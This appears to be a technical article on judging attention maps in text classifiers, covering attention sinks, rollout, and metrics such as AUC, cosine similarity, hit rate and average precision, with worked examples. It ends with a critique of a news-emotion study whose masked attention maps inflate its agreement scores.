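Sinks can also form elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies additional ones in the middle layers, across 11 model families. In the experiments of *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the first token remained a sink in several heads even after the developers gave the model a separate place to put unneeded attention.

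Deleting the special tokens and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one is necessary but may not be enough. If the model doesn't add a start token, the first real word can become the attention sink. News headlines often begin with a name, which an entity recogniser marks as decisive, so the model could score well only because the name comes first.

One published way to find sinks is to add up the attention each token receives from all tokens and flag totals far above the average. Su and colleagues cite a cut-off of 1,000 times the average. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the average total is 1, and no token in a text of $L$ tokens can have a total above $L$. This cut-off therefore can't flag anything in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, which includes most reviews. Short texts need a much lower cut-off.

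### Combining the layers

By the time BERT computes its last layer of attention, the vector at "bland" has been mixed with other tokens' vectors 11 times. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how much this matters. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and it was 96% accurate. They then replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed.

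In the first layer, the classification token's attention ranked the tokens much as the replacement test did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was close to zero in the next three layers and only 0.29 in the last layer.

Their alternative, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds each token's old vector to its new one, so each position keeps some of its earlier content. Rollout approximates this by mixing the head-averaged attention table $W_l$ of layer $l$ half and half with a table $I$ in which every token attends only to itself. It then multiplies the tables of successive layers:

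$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

For example, suppose that in the upper of two layers the classification token has a weight of 0.5 on itself, 0.3 on "soup" and 0.2 on "bland". In the lower layer, "soup" takes half its content from itself and half from "cold", while the classification token and "bland" take theirs only from themselves. Rollout passes half of the 0.3 on to "cold", which leaves "soup" and "cold" with 0.15 each and "bland" with 0.2. The top-ranked word therefore changes from "soup" in the upper layer to "bland" after rollout.

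In the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the replacement test from 0.29 to 0.71. It barely helped with a sentiment classifier, for which Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Across 100 sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's attention and 0.13 for rollout, so neither matched the gradients well.

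Rollout also ignores everything the network does to the vectors apart from averaging them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as an approximation of how the hidden states develop. In most large language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. More positions can therefore attend to early tokens, which biases rollout toward them, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend first adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

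### Tracing attention back to emotional words

Another way to combine the layers is Layer-wise Attention Tracing, which Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, developed for emotion prediction. Their model has six transformer layers with eight heads each, followed by a single attention layer like the one in recurrent classifiers. The method starts with one unit of attention at the top and works downward:

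- In every head, each position receives a share of the unit equal to its weight in the final attention layer.
- In each transformer layer, every position passes its share down to the positions it attends to, in proportion to its attention weights. A lower position's new share is the sum of what it receives.
- At the bottom, the method adds up each word's shares from the eight heads, and a softmax makes the totals for the text sum to one.

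Unlike rollout, this method ignores the old vectors that each layer adds to the new ones. It also follows each head separately down through every layer, although the model combines the heads' outputs after each one. The traced path therefore doesn't exactly match how information moves through the model.

To check the resulting maps, Wu and colleagues used a lexicon in which about 20 volunteers had rated the valence of each of nearly 14,000 words, from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). If the model attends to emotional words, attention should be high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle. They averaged each word's attention over all its occurrences in the test set and fitted a curve:

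$$A_w = b_0 + b_1 \mathrm{Val}_w + b_2 \mathrm{Val}_w^2 + \varepsilon$$

$A_w$ is the average attention to word $w$, $\mathrm{Val}_w$ is its valence and $\varepsilon$ is the error. A positive $b_2$ means the curve is U-shaped. Because the ratings are graded, the test needs no threshold to decide which words are emotional.

They applied it to movie-review sentences in five sentiment classes and to transcripts of people telling stories from their lives. For the transcripts, the model predicted how positive or negative the story was from moment to moment.

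| | Movie reviews | Life stories |
|---|---|---|
| Words in both the test set and the lexicon | 2,335 | 660 |
| $b_2$ for attention (standard error) | 0.283 (0.040) | 0.242 (0.039) |
| p-value for attention | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| p-value for gradient scores | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Attention followed the expected U-shape in both datasets, but only weakly. The reported test statistics and word counts imply that, after allowing for the linear term, the squared term accounts for about 2% of the variation in attention between words in the reviews and 6% in the stories.

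The gradient scores showed no clear U-shape, although they correlated with attention at 0.80 in the reviews. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that looking at attention alone may be useful. But the model may give emotional words more attention than their effect on the output warrants. The maps would then be plausible but not faithful.

### How much the choice changes agreement with people

Recent comparisons show that how layers are combined can determine whether attention seems to match human judgement at all. Mihaila compared two maps from BERT classifiers with words that people had marked as important. For each text, Mihaila selected each map's top-ranked words, taking as many as people had marked per text on average in that dataset. The F1 score combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that were selected, and is 1 for a perfect match.

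| F1 score | Last layer, heads averaged | Rollout | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in movie reviews | 0.327 | 0.133 | 0.258 |
| Hate speech | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.293 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.387 |

On movie reviews, the last layer did better than chance and rollout did much worse than chance. Rollout must have systematically given more weight to words that people had not marked, because a noisy map would score near chance. On hate speech, the choice between the two made almost no difference. The grammar result is little help in judging either map, because selecting 15 words per sentence captured nearly every marked word along with many others.

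The choice of rows also matters. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports that, for models trained to match human highlights in hate speech, averaging the rows of all tokens worked best on an English dataset, while the classification token's row worked best on a Portuguese one.

In large language models, how you combine layers can matter more than how you combine heads. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions with passages containing the answers and measured how highly each attention map ranked the answer words. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random ranking scored 0.113. Rollout scored 0.147. Their own method multiplies each word's attention across layers, so a word needs consistently strong attention to rank high. It scored 0.601 when they took the strongest head in each layer and 0.570 when they averaged the heads.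 However, finding an answer in a passage is easier to check than classification, because the passage contains the exact words people would mark.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on classifying how two sentences relate, whether evidence supports a claim, and which medical profession a biography describes. For each text, they selected as many words as people had highlighted. The table gives the F1 scores for raw attention before any training on the tasks.

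| F1 score | Sentence pairs | Claims and evidence | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.374 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.317 | 0.322 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.287 | 0.339 | 0.265 |
| Random words | 0.265 | 0.339 | 0.220 |

Raw attention scores were often close to chance, especially for claims and evidence. Training Llama-3-8B on the sentence pairs made it much more accurate but left its attention score almost unchanged, at 0.286. The score for a gradient-based map of the same model rose from 0.414 to 0.446. Low agreement between raw attention and people's highlights therefore doesn't mean the model ignores the highlighted words.

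No layer is best for every model. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) correlated attention with eye-tracking records of people reading. The first layer matched best for models like BERT, while a middle or upper layer matched best for most models that generate text. In image tasks, *VIGOR* (2026) found that agreement with the regions people had marked peaked in the middle-to-late layers and dropped sharply near the end, so the last layer can understate agreement.

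With 144 heads to choose from, the layer or head that agrees best with people may score well by luck. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the head on one set of texts and scoring it on another. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) did the equivalent with 200 images, repeating the choice among 32 heads on five splits of the data. Every split led to the same head, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, though the result still describes only one of the 32 heads.

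## Computing AUC, cosine similarity and hit rate

AUC, cosine similarity and hit rate each compare a text's reference map with its attention weights, one per word. They can give conflicting results for the same text because AUC depends only on the order of the weights, cosine similarity depends on their sizes, and hit rate depends on which words pass a threshold. The example below uses made-up weights for a sentence short enough to work through by hand.

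| | The | food | was | cold | but | staff | were | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Reference map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the formulas, $n$ is the number of words, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of word $i$, $M$ is the set of marked words and $k$ is the number of marked words. The base rate is $b = k/n$, which is 0.25 here. All the formulas use the full attention map, including the weights of unmarked words.

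### AUC

AUC is the share of marked–unmarked pairs in which the marked word has the higher weight, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{k(n-k)} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \notin M} \Big( \mathbf{1}(\alpha_i > \alpha_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(\alpha_i = \alpha_j) \Big)$$

Two marked and six unmarked words make 12 pairs. "Wonderful" outweighs all six unmarked words and "cold" outweighs all except "food", so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. If every word had the same weight, all the pairs would be ties and the AUC would be 0.5.

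AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. As a threshold moves down through the weights, the curve plots the share of marked words above the threshold against the share of unmarked words above it. The area under it equals the result of counting pairs.

AUC depends only on the order of the weights, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) makes this point about maps of where people look in images. Researchers therefore don't have to choose between raw and rescaled weights. But AUC also can't distinguish a model that concentrates on a few words from one that weights all words almost equally, if both rank the words in the same order.

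### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats the two maps as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. The reference map contains only ones and zeros, so the dot product is simply the total weight on the marked words, $S$:

$$\cos = \frac{S}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i \in M} \alpha_i$$

In the example, $S$ is 0.45 and the squared weights add up to 0.1988, which gives 0.45/(1.414 × 0.446), or 0.71.

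A cosine of 1 requires equal weights on all the marked words and none on the others. A model that put all its attention on "wonderful" would therefore score only 0.71, the same as the map in the example, even though it put no attention on unmarked words. If one decisive word is enough for the label, cosine similarity penalises the model for relying on just that word.

The next table compares the example with two other maps that rank the words in the same order. In the nearly flat map, the weights run from 0.122 for "The" to 0.128 for "wonderful" in steps of 0.001. The sharply peaked map gives "wonderful" 0.90, "food" 0.05, "cold" 0.02, and the other five words a total of 0.03.

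| | AUC | Weight on marked words | Cosine, raw weights | Cosine after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Example | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Sharply peaked | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

AUC is the same for all three maps. Cosine similarity computed on the raw weights separates the nearly flat map from the others, but min-max scaling removes nearly all of that difference. A reported cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the weights were rescaled first.

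Normalized Scanpath Saliency, a score from research on images, takes the size of the weights into account. It subtracts the mean from every value, divides by the standard deviation and averages the results over the places where people looked, so chance is 0. Applied to words, it gives 1.07 for the nearly flat map, 1.04 for the example and 1.14 for the peaked one. These scores are close because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, much as min-max scaling does, so the measure would not help to detect attention that is almost even.

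### Hit rate and the choice of threshold

Hit rate, which some papers call word probability, is the share of marked words that the model attends to. It needs a rule for what counts as attended. If $A$ is the set of attended words, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A|}$$

Precision is the share of attended words that are marked. Once a threshold turns the attention map into ones and zeros, its cosine similarity with the reference map is the square root of the product of hit rate and precision. Token F1, a related score, is twice that product divided by their sum. The table shows how the threshold changes all four scores in the example.

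| Attended if the weight is at least | Attended words | Hit rate | Precision | Token F1 | Binary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | all eight | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | food, cold, but, staff, wonderful | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.125 (the average weight) | food, cold, wonderful | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | food, wonderful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | wonderful | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

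The hit rate is perfect at the lowest threshold because every word counts as attended. Hit rate is unaffected by attention to unmarked words, so lowering the threshold can never reduce it, whereas precision can rise or fall. The four scores agree at 0.20, as they do whenever the number of attended words equals the number of marked words.

Changing the rule from "at least 0.10" to "above 0.10" raises precision from 0.40 to 0.67 because it drops "but" and "staff", which both have weights of exactly 0.10.

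A fixed threshold for the hit rate is arbitrary. For example, if attention is uniform over an eight-word text, each word has a weight of 0.125, so the hit rate is 1 with a threshold of 0.10 and 0 with 0.20.

AUC avoids the choice of a threshold by using every threshold, but only if the researcher computes it from the original weights. Turning the weights into ones and zeros first creates ties, and AUC becomes the average of hit rate and specificity (the share of unmarked words that the model does not attend to). In the example, this would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.75 with a threshold of 0.10, and to 0.67 with a threshold of 0.20.

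*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) lists three difficulties in scoring attention against human highlights: the weights are continuous, their size depends on the length of the text, and people highlight few words. The paper applies min-max scaling, counts words with scaled weights above 0.5 as attended, and reports recall (the hit rate) and specificity. In the example, this rule selects "food" and "wonderful" but misses "cold", whose scaled weight is 0.46, giving a hit rate of 0.50 and a specificity of 5/6.

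Recall and specificity are easy to mix up. Recall falls when the model misses words that people highlighted, and specificity falls when it attends to more words that they did not highlight. When a training method that concentrates attention raised recall and lowered specificity, the paper mistakenly took the lower specificity to mean that the model was missing plausible words.

### Attention share and base rate

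The total weight on the marked words, $S$, is useful by itself because it is the probability of picking a marked word when one word is drawn at random according to the attention weights. If attention were uniform, $S$ would equal the base rate, so dividing $S$ by the base rate shows how many times their uniform share of attention the marked words receive. In the example this is 0.45/0.25, or 1.8.

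This ratio needs no threshold and depends on the size of the weights, but it does not measure how the model divides attention among the marked words. Putting all the attention on "wonderful" gives the highest possible value, $1/b$, which is 4 here. With a base rate of 0.875, the highest value is 1.14, so ratios from texts or lexicons with very different base rates are not comparable.

Cosine similarity also depends on the base rate $b$, though less obviously. Under uniform attention it equals $\sqrt{b}$, which is 0.50 in the example but 0.94 if seven of the eight words are marked. A large emotion lexicon can easily mark that many. At a base rate of 0.85, a model with uniform attention gets a cosine of 0.92, which looks excellent to anyone who expects chance to be near zero.

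Attention that ranks every marked word above every unmarked one can even have a lower cosine similarity than uniform attention. If "The" is the only unmarked word, the weights in the example rank all seven marked words above it, but their cosine is 0.83, compared with 0.94 for uniform attention. The uneven weights among the marked words lower the cosine more than the low weight on "The" raises it.

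AUC keeps its chance level of 0.5 in this situation but becomes unstable, because it depends on the weight of a single unmarked word. The same model gets an AUC of 1 if that word is "The", which has the lowest weight, and 1/7 if it is "food", which only "wonderful" outweighs.

### Scoring the top of the ranking

Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-weighted words that are marked. It scores only the darkest words on a heat map, which are the ones readers mostly notice. In the example the top two words are "wonderful" and "food", so precision at 2 is 0.50. If $k$ equals the number of marked words in the text, precision, hit rate and token F1 are equal. Sen and colleagues set $k$ this way to select words when they compared the parts of speech that people and models favour. Using a dataset's average number of highlights for every text is simpler, but it selects too many words in some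 texts and too few in others.

Average precision needs no cut-off. It goes down the ranking and averages the precision at each marked word. "Wonderful" is in first place, where precision is 1, and "cold" is in third place, where two of the three words so far are marked. The average of 1 and 2/3 is 0.83. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, computes it as

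$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_t (R_t - R_{t-1})\,P_t$$

where $P_t$ and $R_t$ are the precision and hit rate at the $t$-th threshold, from the highest weight down. It is one way of measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against hit rate and is often abbreviated AUPRC.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, made this area a standard score for attention maps. It used the area for models that give every word a continuous score. For models that select some words and discard the rest, it used token F1 and a more lenient score that compares whole passages. The lenient score divides the number of words two passages share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. "Food was cold" would match a human highlight of "The food was cold" (3/4), but "staff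 were wonderful" would not match "wonderful" (1/3). This score is better suited to models that select phrases than to attention maps, which often pick out isolated words.

### ROC or precision-recall when few words are marked

People highlight only a small part of most texts, and AUC is commonly considered misleading when one class is much smaller than the other. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the usual argument that the ROC curve's false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of all negatives, so it can stay low despite many false positives when negatives are plentiful. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) that the precision-recall plot is better for such data.

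This effect is easy to reproduce with attention. Suppose a 200-word review has four marked words, and ten of the 196 unmarked words receive more attention than all four. The other 186 rank below every marked word, so the AUC is 0.95. Yet the ten darkest words on the heat map are all unmarked, average precision is 0.19, and precision at 4 is zero.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the rule that such cases seem to support. They proved that the two areas differ in how they weigh mistakes, and that imbalance is not the reason to prefer one. For a text without ties, their result amounts to

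$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in M} F_i, \qquad \mathrm{AP} = 1 - (1-b)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{F_i}{G_i}$$

where $F_i$ is the share of unmarked words that outrank marked word $i$, and $G_i$ is the share of all words ranked at least as high as word $i$. Dividing by $G_i$ makes a mistake near the top, where $G_i$ is small, count for more. In the example, $F$ is 0 for "wonderful" and 1/6 for "cold", and $G$ for "cold" is 3/8. The formulas give 11/12 and 5/6, as before.

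Two rankings of the same eight words, two of them marked, show how AUC and average precision differ. In the first ranking, the marked words are in first and fourth place, so two unmarked words outrank one of them. In the second, they are in second and third place, so one unmarked word outranks both. Both rankings put ten of the 12 pairs of marked and unmarked words in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83 for each. Average precision falls from 0.75 in the first ranking to 0.58 in the second, where an unmarked word is in first place.

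McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for comparing models when nobody knows which mistakes will matter most, and when missing a positive is a serious error. They recommend the precision-recall area for tasks like information retrieval, where people act on the top results and false positives are serious. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated the popular rule. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

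Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They simulated three classifiers with fixed performance levels and tested them on 10,000 cases with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, repeating each test 1,000 times. The ROC area stayed the same for each classifier, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. At the same point on one ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect.

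This matters when a researcher compares two lexicons, or news with reviews, because their base rates will differ. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a heart condition, makes the same point about comparing average precision across datasets, but adds that a perfect ranking scores 1 at any base rate. It uses average precision to select models and also reports the ROC area.

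AUC can change with the rule for marking words, even though its chance level is constant. Richardson and colleagues changed only the number of positives, whereas a stricter rule also changes which words are marked. Sen and colleagues measured AUC for a bidirectional network's attention on 50-word restaurant reviews. It was 0.79 when they marked only the words that all three readers had highlighted, about five per review, and 0.64 when they marked every word that at least one reader had highlighted, about 22 per review.

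Richardson and colleagues also propose a partial AUC as a compromise. It covers only the part of the ROC curve where few unmarked words have passed the threshold, for example up to 10%, so it reflects the top of the ranking while keeping a constant chance level. In a 200-word review with ten marked words, 10% of the unmarked words is 19 words. In the eight-word example it is less than one word, so the method is useless for headlines and single sentences.

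It makes sense to report both AUC and average precision for most tests of attention. AUC shows whether marked words generally get more weight than unmarked ones. Average precision more closely reflects what someone sees on a heat map.

### Short texts, ties and software

Richardson and colleagues give the chance level of the precision-recall area as the base rate. That holds for large datasets, but random rankings of a short text do better. Their expected average precision is

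$$\frac{1}{n}\left(H_n + \frac{k-1}{n-1}\,(n - H_n)\right), \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

If two of eight words are marked, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.43. This is above the base rate of 0.25 because a marked word ranked first by chance contributes a precision of 1. Uniform attention scores exactly 0.25, since all the words pass the threshold together. A researcher who compares a short text's average precision with its base rate will therefore often mistake chance for agreement.

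Ties cause a larger problem in software that draws straight lines between the points of the precision-recall curve. Average precision treats the curve as a series of steps. If many words have the same weight, a straight line crosses a wide gap with no data. For uniform attention, a line from a precision of 1 to the base rate $b$ has an area of $(1+b)/2$ beneath it. In the eight-word sentence, this gives an uninformative map a score of 0.63 instead of 0.25. With the example's own weights, which have few ties, the straight-line method gives 0.79, slightly below the average precision of 0.83.

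In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) ran ten programs on one classifier of blood cells and got six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. The classifier output only yes or no, so nearly all its scores were tied. Programs that joined the curve's points with straight lines generally gave the highest values, and those that used average precision gave the lowest. Chen, Miao and colleagues recommend avoiding straight lines and stating the program, its version and its method. scikit-learn's documentation also warns that the straight-line method can be too optimistic. Nevertheless, ferret, a library for evaluating explanations of text classifiers, uses this method to score agreement with human rationales.

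Ties may also have affected ERASER's results. The table gives the precision-recall area that DeYoung and colleagues reported for attention and for random scores.

| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 4,761 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 0.525 | 0.074 |
| Movie reviews | 774 | 0.417 | 0.259 |
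| FEVER (fact checking) | 327 | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 0.606 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 16 | 0.395 | 0.357 |

Attention's high scores on the two datasets with the longest texts, 0.506 and 0.525, may come from tied weights. If the random scores there are close to the base rates, completely tied weights would score 0.507 and 0.537 when straight lines join the points of the precision-recall curve. Gradient scores for the same models were near chance, at 0.016 and 0.072. The average weight in a 4,761-token text is about 0.0002, so rounding could easily produce ties. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and recomputing the scores with average precision would test it.

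On the other five datasets, attention clearly beat random scores only on movie reviews and, by a smaller margin, MultiRC. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention agreed with people better than the alternatives did, but the evidence is weak without the two longest datasets. On e-SNLI, attention scored below both other methods they tested.

### A threshold sweep against a lexicon

A threshold can also apply to a whole vocabulary instead of one text. Li, Wu and Zheng (2020), in *Text Classification with Lexicon from Pre-Attention Mechanism*, built a classifier that weights each word before the network has read its context:

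$$W_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot w_i + b_0)}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the word's vector, and training sets $v$ and $b_0$. These weights lie between 0 and 1 and don't sum to one. A word gets the same weight wherever it appears, so Li and colleagues could rank all the words in a dataset and compare the top of the list with the Subjectivity Lexicon, which has 8,222 words. If $D_p$ is the top fraction $p$ of a vocabulary of $V$ words and $D$ is the set of lexicon words, their score is

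$$L(p) = \frac{|D_p \cap D|}{\lfloor pV \rfloor}$$

This is precision at a variable cut-off. $D$ contained the lexicon's positive and negative words for two sets of movie reviews, and the strongly subjective words for a task that separates opinions from plot summaries.

Li and colleagues found that $L(p)$ was not high but rose as they restricted the list to words with higher attention. They attributed the low values to using a general lexicon for specific datasets. The values are also low because the lexicon has only 7,651 positive or negative words, while the larger movie dataset has 89,527 distinct words. Even a perfect ranking could reach at most 17% for the top half of that vocabulary and 8.5% for all of it. For the smaller movie dataset, with 18,765 distinct words, the limit for the whole vocabulary is 41%, so the heights of the curves are not comparable.

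The increase in the share of lexicon words toward the top of the ranking is better evidence than the size of the share, because a random ranking would give about the same share at every cut-off. An increase therefore means that the model tends to give lexicon words more weight. Dividing $L(p)$ by $L(1)$, the share for the whole vocabulary, would express the share as a multiple of chance and make the datasets easier to compare. However, the sweep counts each distinct word once, so a word that occurs only once counts as much as a common word like "good".

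The same paper shows how raw overlap can fall while the evidence gets stronger. Li and colleagues trained two different networks on the larger movie dataset and compared their highest-weighted words. The top halves of the two lists shared 82.61% of their words, and the top tenths shared 64.34%. Random lists would share 50% and 10%, so the overlap was 1.7 times chance for the top halves and 6.4 times for the top tenths.

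### From one text to a whole test set

Sen and colleagues compute AUC for each review and then average over the reviews. This compares words only with other words in the same text. Weights from texts of different lengths aren't comparable, so words from different texts shouldn't be pooled, even though pooling would give one large set of pairs.

Suppose attention is uniform in a five-word text and a 20-word text, and the lexicon marks three of the five words and two of the 20. Each text has an AUC of 0.5, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the short text has both higher weights and a higher share of marked words. Pooling can also hide agreement between attention and the lexicon. Suppose instead that each text has one marked word, with a weight of 0.40 against 0.15 for each other word in the short text, and 0.145 against 0.045 in the long one. Both AUCs are 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.91. Multiplying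 each weight by the length of its text before pooling corrects both results.

Pooled average precision has another bias. McDermott and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the area under the precision-recall curve favours improvements in groups where positives are more common. Texts with many marked words could therefore dominate the score in a pooled test of attention.

Averaging over texts gives a text with one marked word as much weight as a text with twenty. The problem is worst for the ratio of attention share to base rate. Suppose one text has an attention share of 0.10 and a base rate of 0.01, a ratio of 10, and another has 0.25 for both, a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 5.5, which mostly reflects a single word in the first text. Dividing the average share by the average base rate is steadier, and here gives 1.35.

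AUC is safer for comparing texts of different lengths because it ignores the size of the weights. Using the words that all three readers had highlighted as the reference, Sen and colleagues found that the bidirectional network's AUC fell from 0.79 in 50-word reviews to 0.73 at 100 words and 0.63 at 200. Smaller weights in longer reviews can't explain this drop. Sen and colleagues suggest that long reviews are harder to classify and more often contain conflicting opinions.

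A text with no marked words cannot be scored, because AUC has no pairs to count and hit rate and cosine similarity both divide zero by zero. AUC is also undefined if every word is marked, which can happen to about half of five-word headlines when a large emotion lexicon is used to mark the words. Depending on the software, the result may be an error, a missing value or a zero. A zero is the most harmful because it lowers the average without warning.

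It is usually best to leave out texts in which no words or all words are marked, but this changes which texts the average covers. An opinion lexicon marks no words in "We waited ninety minutes for a table", so a test that drops such reviews covers only those that state their opinion in listed words. Researchers should report how many texts they dropped and use the same texts for every metric, since hit rate and cosine similarity can still be computed when every word is marked, but AUC can't.

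### Choosing a metric

The values in brackets are for uniform attention in the eight-word example.

| Metric | Value under uniform attention | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | The size of the weights | To compare texts or lexicons with different base rates, if each text has several marked and unmarked words |
| Cosine similarity, raw weights | $\sqrt{b}$ (0.50) | Which unmarked words get the attention | Only beside the value for uniform attention on the same texts |
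| Hit rate | 1 if the threshold is at most $1/n$, otherwise 0 | Attention to unmarked words | Together with precision, at a threshold chosen in advance |
| Token F1 | $2b/(1+b)$ if all words pass the threshold (0.40), otherwise 0 | How far each weight is from the threshold | When the model or the explanation selects a definite set of words |
| Precision at $k$ | $b$ on average, with ties broken at random (0.25) | Everything below the top $k$ words | When people will see only the top few words |
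| Average precision | $b$ (0.25) | The size of the weights | When the top of the ranking matters most and base rates are similar |
| Attention share over base rate | 1 | How attention is divided among the marked words | To measure how strongly the model favours marked words |

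## Why masking the attention map with the lexicon inflates the scores

AUC, cosine similarity and hit rate measure agreement properly only if the attention map keeps the weights of the unmarked words. Anoop and colleagues set those weights to zero before computing all three scores. Under their published definitions, a model that gives every word the same weight would get a perfect score, and so would one that puts nearly all its attention on "the".

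### Predicting how readers will feel

The study aimed to predict readers' reactions to news, mostly from votes readers cast on Rappler. The University of Calicut, which hosts the largest dataset, gives the example of a headline about countries banning arrivals from China during a virus outbreak. Of the votes on it, 75% were for fear, 20% for sadness and 5% for anger.

Anoop and colleagues kept five emotions: anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They counted "inspired" as surprise, ignored "amused", "annoyed" and "don't care", and rescaled the votes to sum to one. The model predicts all five shares, so the task is strictly regression rather than classification. The simplest measure of success is still whether the emotion with the highest predicted share is also the readers' top emotion.

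The model is a bidirectional recurrent network whose attention layer uses the last hidden state as its query. A final layer converts the weighted average of the hidden states into the five shares. For each dataset, the researchers used 60% of the texts for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

Before studying the attention weights, Anoop and colleagues checked whether the model needed them. They rebuilt it with the same weight on every word and compared the two versions. The table shows their reported figures for how often each version got the top emotion right.

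| Dataset | Texts | Average words per text | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REN-10k | 10,272 | 29.7 | 60.55% | 54.36% |
| RENh-4k | 4,000 | 31.0 | 50.50% | 46.87% |
| SemEval-2007 | 1,246 | 5.1 | 52.60% | 46.98% |

The predicted profiles also became more accurate as a whole. On REN-10k, their average correlation with the readers' profiles was 0.80 with learned attention and 0.70 with uniform attention. All three gains in accuracy were statistically significant. The gain on SemEval may be partly due to a weak comparison model, because a bidirectional network with no attention layer scored 49.89% there, higher than the version with uniform attention.

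This was a sensible first check, since interpreting the weights would have little point if they made no difference. It shows that unequal weights help the model predict, but not that they help by favouring emotional words and names, because weights that favoured any other informative words would raise accuracy too.

### Three maps and three scores

Anoop and colleagues next looked at individual texts. They found large weights on words like "attack", "threats", "pain" and "suffer" in texts where the model predicted well, but it had often missed such words where it predicted poorly. Readers of the headline "Greek police hunt embassy attackers" mostly reported anger, while the model's top prediction was sadness. According to the paper, "attackers" had zero weight.

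To test the pattern on whole datasets, they defined three maps for each text:

- The document attention map contains the weights that the model produces.
- The external attention map is the reference map, built from the emotion lexicon and the entity recogniser.
- The hybrid attention map is the masked map. It keeps the model's weight for each marked word and has a zero for every unmarked word. In its binary version, each non-zero weight becomes a one.

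All three published scores compare the masked map with the reference map and are averaged over texts. "Behavioural similarity" is the AUC of the masked map with its original weights. "Word similarity" is the cosine of the binary version, and "word probability" is its hit rate. The formulas for cosine and hit rate leave out texts with no marked words, while the formula for AUC includes all texts.

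| Lexicon and dataset | AUC | Cosine | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepecheMood++, REN-10k | 0.8829 | 0.8296 | 0.9043 |
| DepecheMood++, RENh-4k | 0.7096 | 0.6851 | 0.7648 |
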